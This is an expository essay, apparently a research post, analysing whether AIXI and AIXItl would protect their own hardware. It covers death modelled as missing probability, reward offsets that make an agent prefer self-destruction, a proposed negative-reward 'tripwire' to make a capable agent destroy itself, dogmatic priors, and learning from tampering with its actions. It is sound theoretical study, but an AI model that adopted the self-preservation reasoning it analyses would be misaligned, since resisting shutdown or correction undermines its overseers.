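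A halting oracle would let a machine compute those predictions. But if the worlds can use the oracle too, the predictor must also cover programs that use it. Some of these run forever, and a halting oracle for ordinary programs can't identify them. That takes a stronger oracle, one that answers halting questions about programs with the first oracle. If the worlds can use the stronger oracle, the predictor needs an even stronger one. Kusum notes that this obstruction arises with any deterministic oracle.

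The diagonal argument gives the same result more quickly. Whatever oracle the predictor uses, a world with the same oracle can run the predictor and print the bit it predicts is less likely. Avoiding this requires a different kind of oracle. Reflective oracles answer randomly in exactly the cases where a definite answer would be contradictory.

### What AIXItl computes

Hutter's computable version of AIXI is AIXItl. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, he aims for a system at least as good as any program that takes at most $t$ steps per action. Ideally the system would also take only $t$ steps, but the realistic aim is $c\cdot t$ for some constant $c$, which turns out to be enormous.

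An obvious design would run every short program for a limited time and keep whichever had the highest expected reward under AIXI's universal prior. But no program can compute that expected reward. So in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, Hutter has each candidate program output a rating along with its action. The rating is the candidate's own estimate of the future reward it will collect. A candidate could of course give itself an absurdly high rating, so AIXItl admits only candidates with a mathematical proof that they never overrate themselves. It works like this:

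1. Go through every string of a fixed length $l_P$, check whether it is a valid proof that some program never overrates itself, and keep the programs that have one.
2. Discard any program longer than $l$ bits.
3. At each step of the agent's life, run all the remaining programs on the history so far. Cut each one off after $t$ steps and give it a rating of zero if it hasn't finished.
4. Take the action that comes with the highest rating, receive the next percept, and go back to step 3.

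The programs AIXItl considers are agents, though people often describe them as models of the world. AIXItl always rates at least as high as any program within its limits that has a short enough proof, and as the limits grow, its behaviour converges to AIXI's. Hutter lists some weaknesses, including that AIXItl misses good programs whose proofs are too long to find.

Each action takes roughly $2^l\cdot t$ steps. Let $l$ be 100 bits, about the length of a twelve-letter word in a text file, and let $t$ be one million steps. Then AIXItl needs about

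$$2^{100}\times 10^6\ \approx\ 1.3\times10^{36}$$

steps to choose one action. A machine that performs $10^{18}$ steps a second, roughly the speed of the largest supercomputers, would take about 40 billion years, nearly three times the age of the universe. The search for proofs comes on top, though only once. Its cost grows as $l_P^2\cdot 2^{l_P}$, so proofs of 1,000 bits, about two lines of text, would take around $10^{307}$ steps.

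So AIXItl is not among its own candidates. Its code may well be short enough, since the procedure above is short to write down, but a candidate gets only a million steps per action. Raising $t$ to $10^{36}$ would admit the old AIXItl as a candidate, but the new AIXItl would need about $10^{66}$ steps, so the regress that arose with oracles also arises with finite step limits.

AIXItl also inherits AIXI's Cartesian form. A candidate overrates itself if its rating exceeds the expected reward, under AIXI's universal prior, of following its policy from now on. This standard assumes that the policy will still be running later. A candidate could therefore give itself a high rating for a plan to use a button that only a falling anvil can unlock, and the proof that it never overrates itself could still be valid.

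### Can an approximation treat the rest as noise?

Yudkowsky complained that AIXItl couldn't model programs of its own size. A defender can answer that AIXItl doesn't need to model them exactly. People can't calculate what a computer chip will do next, but they know that it gets warm and stops if unplugged.

Bayesian learning handles this quite naturally. Suppose each percept shows two lamps. One alternates between on and off, and the other depends on a calculation far too long for the agent to carry out. One hypothesis treats both lamps as fair coins, so it gives each percept a probability of 1/4. Another predicts the first lamp correctly and treats the second as a coin, so it gives each percept 1/2. After 20 percepts, the second hypothesis has gained a factor of $2^{20}$, about a million, over the first. It wins even if its description is 15 bits longer. The agent ends up certain about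 the lamp it can predict and suitably unsure about the other. (Logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them, treats this kind of uncertainty more carefully.)

I don't see a good answer to this for ordinary hardware. An approximation of AIXI could learn a lot about the machine it runs on without being able to simulate it.

But a universal prior doesn't always separate pattern from noise this neatly. Wyeth and Hutter report a theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane about sequences in which every second bit copies the bit before it, while the other bits follow no computable rule. For some of these sequences, the universal prior never settles on the copying rule, and its probability for the copied bit keeps falling noticeably short of 1. The missing probability is on the sequence ending, not on the wrong bit, so the predictor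 does learn the rule if we rescale its probabilities for 0 and 1 to add up to 1 at each step. Rescaling is known to help when the rule is deterministic, but Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it works for rules that involve chance, and they leave the question open.

A stronger limit on the noise reply is that some things only look like noise to the agent. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Suppose AIXItl is the second player, and its opponent has enough computing power to run AIXItl and copy its choice. If AIXItl treats the opponent as a fair coin, it expects to win half the rounds, but it loses all of them. AIXItl may eventually learn that it always loses, but it will keep losing because it chooses by a fixed rule that the opponent can run. This is the diagonal argument with rewards added. The case is unusual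 because the opponent needs more computing power than AIXItl, but a computable world can contain such an opponent.

The noise reply also does not affect the repeated maximization in the agent's planning formula. Even under a hypothesis in which an anvil crushes the processor and stops its output, the agent's plan still assigns the best action to every later step.

### Does an ideal have to be buildable?

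Defenders of AIXI can also say that nobody meant to build it. Hutter argued from the start that a formal theory can be a large step towards solving a problem even if nobody can compute it. Genewein and colleagues compare AIXI to thermodynamics, which does not immediately provide plans for an engine, and describe it as a limit that computable agents can approach from below.

Leike and Hutter set a stricter test. They require an ideal agent to be at least limit-computable, because they consider an ideal "useless" if an ordinary computer can't approximate it. The near-optimal versions of AIXI pass, but the test is still lenient, since Hutter says that convergence is extremely slow and has no direct practical use.

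I think this answers the existence claim. Physicists learn a lot from frictionless planes even though no such plane exists. The representation claim is harder to dismiss this way. A frictionless plane is a good ideal because real planes behave more like it as we polish them. With AIXItl, the theory leaves out the agent's own computation, which doesn't shrink as the approximation improves. If the time limit for each candidate stays the same, each extra bit of $l$ doubles the work AIXItl does per action. This hardly matters for a chess program, because nothing on the board can reach the computer, but it does matter for a robot with an anvil above it.

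Passing the computability test does not make an agent careful either. Leike and Hutter later constructed a limit-computable agent whose average shortfall from the best possible value tends to zero in every computable world, a guarantee that AIXI lacks. The agent achieves this by deliberately exploring whenever it expects to learn enough. But the guarantee compares the agent only with the best it could still do from its current position. If an early action leaves every policy with a reward of zero, the agent's shortfall from then on is also zero, and it still satisfies the theorem.

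### What if physics isn't computable?

The existence claim assumes that the world is computable. Genewein and colleagues call it a widely accepted conjecture that a Turing machine can simulate any physical process with finite resources. They also mention a dissenter, the physicist Roger Penrose, who has proposed that understanding consciousness may require new and possibly incomputable physics. If he is right, the existence claim may fail for our world, though incomputable physics wouldn't necessarily provide a usable oracle.

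Leike and Hutter's results indicate that a working halting oracle would be enough to build an agent that gets arbitrarily close to AIXI's expected reward. Exact AIXI might require the next oracle up, which answers halting questions about machines with halting oracles.

Suppose someone builds the near-optimal agent, and its halting oracle is a box on the same desk. Each day, a screen on the box shows whether the next program on a standard list halts. The agent can work out every answer in advance because it uses the box for its own computations. But it still considers only Hutter's class of environments, and none of them predicts the whole sequence correctly, since one that did would be a program that solves the halting problem. So the agent looks for a lower semicomputable cause of what the screen shows and treats whatever that cause doesn't explain as chance.

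## Could AIXI learn that an anvil would end it?

The behaviour claim assumes that an anvil can hit AIXI, but no computable world can contain AIXI. Both sides of the debate therefore imagine a robot with a chip in its head that somehow runs AIXI exactly. They leave Hutter's formula unchanged and argue about how AIXI would interpret an anvil hanging above the chip.

### Death as missing probability

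AIXI already has something that looks like a concept of death. Its hypotheses are semimeasures, so the probabilities they give to the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the agent's chance of dying at that step. After a history $h$ and an action $a$, environment $\nu$ gives death the probability

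$$L_\nu(ha)=1-\sum_{e}\nu(e\mid ha).$$

A dead agent never sees anything again. It can't act again either, because its policy chooses each action from a history that ends in a new percept, and no new percept arrives.

An agent like AIXI can take death into account without the explicit DEATH symbol that Xia proposed. Martin and colleagues take any environment and add a death percept with a reward of 0. This percept gets exactly the missing probability, and once it has appeared it repeats forever. They prove that every policy has the same expected reward in the old environment and the new one, because futures without the death percept have the same probabilities and rewards in both, and each step with the death percept adds zero.

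This partly answers Dewey's objection that AIXI assumes it will choose the best action at every later step. In a branch where the percepts stop, the formula has no later actions to maximise over and no later rewards to add. Hutter's original formula penalises an early end more, because it ignores all the rewards in any future that ends early. With $m=10$ and a reward of 1 per step, a life that is sure to end after nine steps has a value of 0 under the original formula and 9 under the newer one. But Dewey's objection still holds for every hypothesis in which the percepts continue after the anvil lands, so AIXI's behaviour depends on how much weight those hypotheses have.

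Leike and Hutter (2015) are less committed to this interpretation in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They note that the missing probability could equally mean that the environment ends, and they regard semimeasures as mainly a technical trick. A reward maximiser would behave the same way under either interpretation.

### Why the zero point of the rewards matters

The equivalence has a strange consequence, which is that death is worth 0 wherever the other rewards lie. Say the robot gets 0.5 a step for as long as it lives, and each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Living is then worth

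$$0.5\,(1+0.9+0.9^2+\cdots)=\frac{0.5}{1-0.9}=5,$$

and death is worth 0, so the robot wants to live. Now subtract 1 from every reward. The robot gets −0.5 a step, which makes living worth −5. Death is still worth 0, so the robot prefers to die.

Normally, subtracting a constant from every reward changes nothing about how an agent behaves, because every policy loses the same amount. That would be true here too if death were an explicit state whose reward moved with the others. Its reward would drop from 0 to −1 a step, death would be worth −10, and the robot would choose to live at −5. But when death is only missing probability, its reward of 0 doesn't appear anywhere in the formula, so it stays put when the designer shifts the rest. (Multiplying every reward by a positive number is harmless. If we double them, living is worth 10 and death is still worth 0.)

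Martin and colleagues prove two results about an agent they call AIμ, which maximises reward like AIXI but knows the true environment from the start. If rewards are never negative and some action has a positive value, AIμ never takes an action that leads to certain immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. They suggest that designers could use negative rewards as a tripwire, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough, before it could improve itself into a superintelligence. They admit that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous.

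Even with positive rewards, the theorem rules out only actions that are certain to kill the robot. Suppose a lever kills the robot with probability 0.1 and otherwise raises its reward to 0.6 a step from then on. Pulling the lever is worth $0.9\times 6=5.4$ and leaving it alone is worth 5, so the robot pulls it.

The bigger limitation is that AIμ starts with a correct model of what an anvil does. The theorems show how an agent would value death if it expected to die, but not whether AIXI, which has to learn what an anvil does, would come to expect one to kill it.

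### What AIXI learns by surviving

Suppose AIXI has just two hypotheses and gives each probability ½. In the risky one, the agent has a 10% chance of dying at each step, whatever it does. In the safe one, it never dies. The two hypotheses otherwise predict the same percepts.

AIXI initially estimates a 5% chance of dying at the next step. Each step it survives multiplies the weight of the risky hypothesis by 0.9 relative to the safe one. After 20 steps, the risky hypothesis has a probability of about 0.11, and AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step has fallen to 1.1%. After 50 steps, that estimate is about 0.05%. If the risky hypothesis is true, the actual chance is 10% at every step.

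Martin and colleagues prove this in general. They compare a risky environment with a safe version of it, made by rescaling the percept probabilities to add up to 1. The weight of the risky environment relative to the safe one never rises, and it falls whenever the agent survives a risky step. They also prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying tends to zero in any computable environment, even a risky one.

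AIXI would correct an ordinary mistake from experience. If it underestimated how often a lamp fails, the lamp would eventually fail and AIXI would raise its estimate. But the only evidence that could favor the risky environment over its safe twin is the agent's death, and the agent can't learn from that. Martin and colleagues call this an observation selection effect, meaning that the agent sees only histories in which it survived.

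The inference is good. If half of all agents start in each world, only about 1 in 200 of those in the risky world are alive after 50 steps, so nearly all of the survivors who think they are safe really are. In a world with a constant 10% risk, nobody survives forever, so the theorem about the limit describes the beliefs of an ever smaller group of survivors. The theorem also assumes that the true environment is in AIXI's class. According to the representation claim, this assumption fails for an AIXI inside its own world.

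The theorem only covers the actions that AIXI actually takes, so it doesn't show that AIXI must grow careless about anvils. Martin and colleagues give the example of an agent at a cliff, where one action is always safe and the other, jumping, kills the agent at once. As long as AIXI doesn't jump, the hypothesis that jumping is fatal and the hypothesis that it is harmless predict the same percepts, so their relative weights don't change. AIXI becomes sure that it will go on living, but it may still believe that a jump would kill it.

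As with the cliff, years of safe work at a bench don't change the robot's prior confidence that it would survive a falling anvil, unless the fatal and harmless hypotheses disagree about something else that it can see.

### Souls and pain

Hutter has long insisted that AIXI wouldn't drop an anvil on its own head. In conversations with Cole Wyeth, his co-author in work on embeddedness failures, he has pointed out that people historically believed in a soul separate from the body and mostly managed fine. If dualism made an agent careless with its body, these people should have been careless with theirs.

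In a comment on *The Problem with AIXI*, Wyeth describes how Hutter expects AIXI to learn about its body. When you write on paper, you can see your hand and the pen as well as the words. AIXI could watch itself through its camera in the same way and build a model of its hardware, except perhaps the part that produces and stores its actions.

One problem with the comparison is that people may not act on what they say about souls. V_V, another commenter on the essay, noted that religious people wear helmets and go to hospital, and concluded that in practice they treat death as bad. Unlike them, AIXI always acts on its formula. Bensinger also finds it easy to imagine an agent that learns the wrong lesson from small injuries. Some people think that damage to part of the brain impairs the mind while complete destruction sets it free, and AIXI might extrapolate in the same way.

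People also have pain, which protects them whatever they believe about the soul. Those who can't feel it often injure themselves badly, sometimes by walking on a damaged foot until the wound turns septic. So the example of the believers suggests that dualists can do well if they have something like pain to warn them, not that dualism is harmless on its own.

Designers could give AIXI a similar alarm, with sensors in the robot's body that lower the reward whenever something presses too hard on the casing. AIXI wouldn't need to know what its body is, because it could learn what causes the signal the same way it learns everything else. The sensors would also work when no trainer is there to press a reward button.

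The weakness of pain is that it gives death the wrong price. Go back to the robot that gets 0.5 a step, and suppose that every injury so far has cut its reward to zero for three steps. It now considers a plan that involves dropping an anvil on its head and would raise its reward to 0.7 a step afterwards. If it expects one more injury like the others, it values the plan at

$$0.9^3\times\frac{0.7}{1-0.9}=0.729\times 7\approx 5.1.$$

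Staying put is worth 5, so the robot drops the anvil. If its injuries had lasted four steps, the plan would be worth about 4.6 and the robot would leave the anvil alone. In both cases, the robot is calculating how much reward it would lose to a temporary injury.

A commenter called Peterdjones thought that pain was good enough, because it trains most people out of suicidally stupid behaviour, and that a foolish AIXI would only be a waste of money. Bensinger replied that pain doesn't stop people texting while they drive. He also distinguished AIXI's mistake from that of a newborn that has never seen anything dangerous. The newborn may hurt itself because it lacks data, which no designer can avoid entirely, but he thought AIXI's mistake comes from a biased prior, which a better theory might fix.

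That distinction is useful, but it makes the behaviour claim harder to establish. If a young AIXI drops an anvil on itself, that doesn't show that its dualism was to blame, because an agent that perfectly understood its own place in the world but had no experience of heavy objects might do the same. Supervised training would help both agents. AIXI might be easier to supervise than a child, since it explores only when the expected reward justifies it. But it is unclear how long the lessons would last once supervision ended.

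### The end of the world or the end of the agent?

Bensinger argues in the comments on *The Problem with AIXI* that even if AIXI learned to expect its percepts to stop when the anvil lands, it still wouldn't believe that it would die. A program that halts predicts that everything ends, not that the world goes on without AIXI.

Cyan, who had questioned Bensinger's simplicity argument, disagreed. He argued that AIXI's hypotheses are programs that can simulate a whole universe, so they can easily simulate a room with a crushed robot in it. He couldn't grasp what it is like not to exist. He knew only that he wouldn't learn or act after his death, and he thought an AI would need to know no more than that.

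Cyan seems to be right about AIXI. AIXI maximizes only its own rewards, and it gets none after its death whether the room is still there or not. Each action therefore has the same value under both beliefs, so they can't lead to different choices.

Bensinger's point matters for an agent that is supposed to care about the world. V_V gave the example of a spaceship that could save the Earth by crashing into an asteroid. If the ship's computer has the goal of saving the Earth, it has to compare two futures in which it may no longer exist. AIXI gives the crash a value of zero from the moment of impact, however many people it saves. That is a good reason to want a different kind of agent, but the error here is that an agent like AIXI is too reluctant to destroy itself.

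Bensinger's version of the complaint was that AIXI can consider every physical hypothesis, but not every hypothesis about which object in the world is itself. V_V answered with a program that responds to AIXI's next action, then ignores later ones and hands control to a subroutine called AGENT inside the simulated world. If that program is right and AIXI drops the anvil on AGENT now, AIXI loses all the reward that AGENT would have earned for it. AGENT can't be an exact copy of AIXI, because the program is computable, but it could be an approximation. V_V conceded that it is unclear how AIXI would come to give such programs much weight when some mistakes are permanent. People seem to manage through instinct and teaching, and he thought something similar might work for AIXI.

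### Learning from another machine's destruction

AIXI can't learn from its own death, but it might learn from the death of something else. Two thought experiments in the comments on *The Problem with AIXI* test this idea.

The first is itaibn0's AIXI that runs on several machines, which in this example are in different cities. Another commenter, lmm, accepted that the agent would learn what it loses with each machine but asked why it would mind. lmm's argument was that after losing its machine in New York, the agent could still infer from other evidence that New York exists. It might see the machine as a helpful ally that it has no special reason to protect. In reply, itaibn0 said that the agent controls its machines far more precisely than it could control an ally, and that it should protect anything that reliably carries out its wishes.

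A numerical example supports itaibn0's argument. Suppose ten machines each bring in 0.05 units of reward per step. Accidents destroy three of them, and each time AIXI's reward drops by 0.05. The simplest rule that fits is that a destroyed machine earns nothing. From this rule, AIXI can work out, without any concept of death, that losing all ten would leave it with no reward. To expect anything else, it would need a more complicated rule that makes an exception for the last machine.

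The example is limited because the agent learns only about its sensors and actuators in each city, while its reasoning continues undisturbed. itaibn0 acknowledged that the agent might behave irrationally in other cases, such as when it considers cutting the cables between its machines.

The second thought experiment, by matheist, puts several copies of AIXItl in one room. They have cameras and mirrors, and each can plug into the others and read their observations and rewards. Over the years, one of them might conclude that the simplest explanation of its own history also explains the machines around it. Then an anvil falls on one of them. The others plug into it, find garbage in place of its observations and rewards, and decide to avoid anvils.

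A commenter called cromulented made two objections. The first is that machine A's percepts don't stop when the anvil crushes machine B; A receives another input like any other. The second is that AIXItl can't fit a full model of itself into its hypotheses, so it can't fit a full model of its twin there either.

The first objection is true, but all of AIXItl's evidence consists of inputs. A needs only a rough rule about machines of this shape, which is less than the second objection requires. The important question is whether the rule A learns from B also applies to A.

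The dispute between Bensinger and Cyan over which program needs the extra bits applies here too. After the accident, A already needs a rule about crushed machines to explain what happened to B. If the shortest program for A's own percepts describes A as one more machine in the room, exempting A from the rule takes extra bits. But if that program treats A's percepts as separate from the machines in the room, applying the rule to A takes extra bits, and Bensinger is right.

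The twin gives us a reason to expect the first case, because one explanation of two similar histories is usually shorter than two separate ones. This is a plausible guess about program lengths, but nobody has proved it for AIXI.

### Why trial and error can't settle it

Any learner has the same problem, because it can learn from a mistake only if it survives, as a child does after touching a hot stove. If one of 100 unfamiliar levers is fatal, an agent that insists on trying each one will die before it has learned about them all. An agent can avoid the fatal lever only if its prior or indirect evidence already gives it some reason to suspect that lever.

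AIXI doesn't necessarily try every action, so a bias in its prior against some action can last forever, as Leike and Hutter point out. Adding an exploration component can reduce the bias. Their example, BayesExp, explores enough to overcome its prior, but it has to take some actions that it expects to be very harmful or dangerous. If its prior wrongly treated dropping an anvil as dangerous, it would have to drop one to correct the mistake.

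### It depends on the reference machine

AIXI's prior depends on the choice of universal Turing machine. This choice hardly matters for prediction, because it changes the number of errors on a computable sequence by at most a constant, and a predictor can make 50 extra errors and then be right forever. But a single extra error could destroy an agent, if the error is to drop an anvil on itself. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no guarantee comparable to the predictor's bound on errors.

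They prove this with what they call a dogmatic prior. Take any computable policy $\pi$ and an ordinary universal mixture $\xi$. Now construct an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$. The first time the agent does anything else, $\nu$ sends it to hell, which means a reward of 0 forever. Then choose a small number $\varepsilon$ and mix the two:

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

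This is also a universal mixture, since it gives some weight to every environment in AIXI's class. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, AIXI is about 99% sure that it is in $\nu$. If the best possible future is worth 1, leaving $\pi$ is worth less than 0.01, because there is only a 1% chance that leaving doesn't lead to hell. So AIXI follows $\pi$ as long as the expected value of $\pi$ is above 0.01. While it follows $\pi$, $\nu$ and $\xi$ predict the same percepts, so AIXI never finds out that hell isn't real.

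The policy $\pi$ can be anything a program can carry out, such as "never touch an anvil" or "drop the anvil on your head at step 10". The second may have a very low value under $\xi$, but never exactly zero, because $\xi$ gives some weight to worlds that reward it. Leike and Hutter show that, for any given number of steps, AIXI follows the policy throughout if $\varepsilon$ is small enough. Whether AIXI drops the anvil at step 10 or stays away from anvils for a million steps therefore depends on the choice of universal machine.

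They also construct a prior that makes AIXI indifferent between all its actions over a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps. If there are two actions, each program starts with a key of $m$ random bits, which determines at each step whether to swap the agent's action for the other. Averaged over all the keys, the agent's choice makes no difference to what it sees. Every policy is then optimal, and whether the robot drops the anvil depends on how the designer breaks ties.

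Nobody would choose these machines except to prove a point. Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, but they know of no good definition of a natural machine. One could require the chosen machine to run programs written for some standard machine with only a few extra bits, but somebody would still have to choose the standard machine. This test may not even exclude a dogmatic machine, which with $\varepsilon=0.01$ needs only 7 extra bits to run the original machine's programs.

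AIXI would destroy itself with some reference machines and not with others, so the behaviour claim is false if it means that AIXI would do so whatever the machine. Neither side has proved what AIXI would do with a machine chosen without any policy in mind. To prove it, they would have to take a particular history, such as the robot's years at the bench or the accident to its twin, and compare the total weight of the programs that end the rewards when the anvil lands with the total weight of those that continue them.

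## Can AIXI treat damage to itself as interference with its actions?

People can learn that their minds are physical without dying. When a surgeon stimulates someone's brain with an electrode, the person's behaviour changes, which makes it easy to guess what a falling anvil would do. Cole Wyeth asked whether AIXI could learn the same lesson from electrodes in its chip. He and Hutter disagreed about the answer for some time, until they noticed that they were using slightly different definitions of AIXI. The two definitions give the same actions as long as AIXI itself chose every action in its history, which is no longer true once electrodes have changed some of them.

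### What AIXI does after someone else's move

A history is on-policy if every action in it is one the policy would have chosen at that point, and off-policy otherwise.

AIXI is the policy with the highest expected total reward from the first step on, and only on-policy histories contribute to that total. If AIXI would go left at step 1, what it would do at step 2 after going right does not affect the total. So the definition does not specify off-policy behaviour. Wyeth and Hutter point out in a footnote that an optimal policy may ignore the choice rule off-policy, even though the rule's row of maxima gives an action for any history.

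*Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) calls two agents "traditionally equivalent" if they act alike in every history they can produce. No ordinary environment can distinguish such agents, but an environment that can simulate the agent can. For example, it can give a reward at the start only to agents that would take action A if they had just taken action B. Two agents that in practice always take A may differ in what they would do after B, so one may get this reward and the other may not.

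Hutter wrote the optimal policy in two ways. One form chooses each action using the recorded history, including past actions. The other uses only the percepts and works out each past action from what the policy would have done at that point. Hutter states a theorem that the two forms take the same actions. In his setup, the agent writes its actions directly onto a tape that the environment reads, and nothing can change them on the way. If something can change the actions before the environment reads them, the two forms are no longer equivalent.

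The usual way to extend AIXI off-policy is to accept the recorded actions. Wyeth compares this version to someone who takes over a video game after watching a clumsy friend play, having seen both the buttons and the screen. The friend's bad moves show what happens when a player makes them, but the fact that the friend made them is not evidence about the game's rules. Likewise, if electrodes make AIXI do something foolish, this version carries on from there without trying to infer why it happened.

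Wyeth's alternative ignores the recorded actions and recalculates them. It needs a fixed way to break ties, so that AIXI's policy gives exactly one action for each history. Write $\pi_{\text{AIXI}}$ for that policy. The recalculated actions are then

$$a^*_t := \pi_{\text{AIXI}}(a^*_1e_1\,a^*_2e_2\ldots a^*_{t-1}e_{t-1}).$$

The first action $a^*_1$ depends on no history. The second depends on $a^*_1$ and the first percept, and so on up to the present. The recalculating version, $\pi_{\text{off}}$, takes the action $a^*_t$ at step $t$, regardless of its recorded past actions. Recalculating requires roughly $t$ times as much work as a single decision, but Wyeth argues that it doesn't make the near-optimal versions of AIXI any less computable.

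Wyeth compares the idea to the "reality check" of Alexander and colleagues. An agent with a reality check also compares its history with what it would have done. If it finds a mismatch, it freezes, repeating its first action forever. Alexander and colleagues had simulated histories in mind, so in their setting the real agent never freezes. But if an electrode changed even one of its actions, it would freeze, whereas Wyeth's agent would keep choosing its actions.

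A designer could also have the machine log each choice before it reaches the wires. The log would be enough to detect tampering after that point, but an electrode might change the log too. Recalculating the choice avoids this risk because it doesn't need a log.

### Moving the damage into the environment

Let $a_t$ be the action that the agent chooses and $a'_t$ the action that actually happens. Wyeth describes tampering by an interference function

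$$f(a'_t\mid a'_{<t}\,a_t,\,e_{<t}),$$

which gives the probability that $a'_t$ happens if the agent chooses $a_t$. The subscript $<t$ stands for everything before step $t$. The function depends on earlier actions because one of them may have dropped an anvil.

Suppose a robot has two levers, left and right. Engineers have tampered with its wiring so that while a light is on, the robot's choice is reversed nine times in ten. If the robot chooses left while the light is on, $f$ gives probability 0.9 to the right lever moving. When the light is off, the lever it chooses always moves.

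There are two places to put this tampering. One is in the agent. The corrupted policy $f\circ\pi$ describes what an onlooker would see the robot do:

$$(f\circ\pi)(a'_t\mid a'e_{<t}) := \sum_{a_t} f(a'_t\mid a'_{<t}\,a_t,\,e_{<t})\;\pi(a_t\mid a'e_{<t}).$$

If $\pi$ always chooses left, $f\circ\pi$ pulls the right lever in nine of ten steps with the light on.

The other place is the world. The extended environment $\mu_f$ receives the agent's choices, turns them into actions with $f$, and passes those actions on to the original environment $\mu$:

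$$\mu_f(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) := \sum_{a'_{1:t}}\mu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a'_{1:t})\prod_{i=1}^{t} f(a'_i\mid a'_{<i}\,a_i,\,e_{<i}).$$

In the video game, this corresponds to a friend in another room who sometimes hacks in and changes the player's moves. To the player, the hacking is part of how the game works. If $\mu$ and $f$ are computable, then $\mu_f$ is too, so AIXI's hypothesis class already contains it.

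Wyeth's theorem says that the two descriptions are equivalent for the recalculating version. Let $\mu^{\pi}(e_{1:t})$ be the probability of the percepts $e_{1:t}$ when policy $\pi$ acts in environment $\mu$. Then

$$\mu^{\,f\circ\pi_{\text{off}}}(e_{1:t}) = (\mu_f)^{\pi_{\text{AIXI}}}(e_{1:t}).$$

A damaged recalculating AIXI in the original world receives the same percepts as an undamaged AIXI would in the world that includes the damage. Rewards are part of the percepts, so the two also have the same expected reward.

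The proof takes a few lines. When the corrupted version acts in $\mu$, the probability of the actions $a'_{1:t}$ together with the percepts $e_{1:t}$ is

$$\mu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a'_{1:t})\prod_{i=1}^{t}\sum_{a_i} f(a'_i\mid a'_{<i}\,a_i,\,e_{<i})\;\pi_{\text{off}}(a_i\mid a'e_{<i}).$$

But $\pi_{\text{off}}$ ignores $a'$ and chooses $a^*_i$ with certainty, so only one term of each inner sum survives:

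$$\mu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a'_{1:t})\prod_{i=1}^{t} f(a'_i\mid a'_{<i}\,a^*_i,\,e_{<i}).$$

Summing this over all possible $a'_{1:t}$ gives $\mu_f(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a^*_{1:t})$, by the definition of $\mu_f$. An undamaged AIXI takes exactly the actions $a^*_{1:t}$ when it sees these percepts, so the sum is also the probability that it sees them in $\mu_f$.

The same proof fails for the accepting version because its choice at step $i$ depends on the earlier entries of $a'$. Different terms of the last sum would contain different choices, so the sum wouldn't equal $\mu_f$ for any single sequence of actions.

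### What each version learns about the light

Suppose the left lever pays 1 and the right lever pays 0, and a camera shows the robot which lever moved. The robot has practised with the light off and knows what the levers pay. For steps with the light on, it considers only these hypotheses:

- the lever it chooses moves (probability 0.90),
- either lever may move, with even odds (0.05),
- its choice is reversed nine times in ten (0.05).

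When the light comes on for the first time, both versions choose left, which they value at 0.93, compared with 0.07 for right. The wiring reverses the choice, so the right lever moves and the reward is 0.

The accepting version finds "right" in its record and sees on the camera that the right lever moved, as the first hypothesis predicts when the agent chooses right. The recalculating version works out that it chose left, and given that choice, the first hypothesis assigns probability zero to the right lever moving. The table shows the probabilities after this step and after ten steps with the light on, nine of which were reversed.

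| | Chosen lever moves | Even odds | Reversed nine in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting, after 1 step | 0.968 | 0.027 | 0.005 |
| Recalculating, after 1 step | 0 | 0.357 | 0.643 |
| Accepting, after 10 steps | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | almost 0 |
| Recalculating, after 10 steps | 0 | 0.025 | 0.975 |

The accepting version records every reversed choice as another case in which the recorded lever was the one that moved, so tampering makes it more confident that nothing interferes. It keeps choosing left, expecting a reward of nearly 1 each time, but gets 0.1 on average. The recalculating version switches to right after the first reversal and gets 0.9 on average. Over 100 steps with the light on, the accepting version collects about 10 units of reward and the recalculating version about 89.

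Langlois and Everitt (2021) prove in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that some practical learning algorithms settle on the policy that would be best if nothing altered their actions. Like the accepting version, these algorithms therefore don't learn to avoid damaging themselves.

### Would it conclude that its choices don't matter?

The recalculating version never treats its own choices as events in the world. *AIXI and Existential Despair* raises the concern that, if this version learned the physics of its chip well enough, it might conclude that physics moves the levers and that its choices have no effect.

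Wyeth's answer is that the two explanations make different predictions. When nobody is tampering, the rule "the lever I choose moves" is right every time, and the agent can apply it with certainty because it can recalculate its choices. A rule based on the physics of the chip would have to predict what AIXI will choose, which is very hard, and no hypothesis in AIXI's class can do it exactly for every history. If the physical rule gives the correct lever a probability of 0.8 at each step, then after 50 steps the evidence favours the other rule by about 70,000 to 1. While an electrode controls the arm, the physical rule has the advantage. So the agent should learn the conditions under which its choices have an effect.

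This depends on the agent's choices being hard to predict. The lever robot always chooses left when the light is off, so the rule "the left lever moves when the light is off, whatever I choose" fits its record perfectly. The mistake is harmless here. Both choices are worth the same under that rule, so the robot's action still depends on the hypotheses under which its choice matters.

### From electrodes to anvils

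Wyeth's argument about anvils assumes that before the engineers give AIXI powerful arms, they let it learn about the outside world and tamper with its chip in ways that do no lasting harm. The tampering follows the laws of physics, so a hypothesis $\mu_f$ in which $\mu$ contains those laws and $f$ applies them to the chip will predict the results well. Wyeth expects this hypothesis to have a reasonably large prior weight too, because a program that already contains the physics of the world needs few extra bits to apply it to one more object. Such a hypothesis implies that crushing the chip could interfere with every later action, and that AIXI might never receive reward again.

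Suppose the robot at the workbench, which drops the anvil only if $p$ is above 0.6, starts with $p$ at 0.7. If tampering shows the recalculating version how its actions depend on the chip, $p$ could fall below 0.6, and the robot would then stay at the bench without dropping the anvil. The accepting version gets no such evidence from its own altered actions.

The formula still picks the best action on every day after the anvil. But if $f$ keeps the arm still whatever the robot chooses, all those actions have the same value, so choosing the best one adds nothing to the anvil's value.

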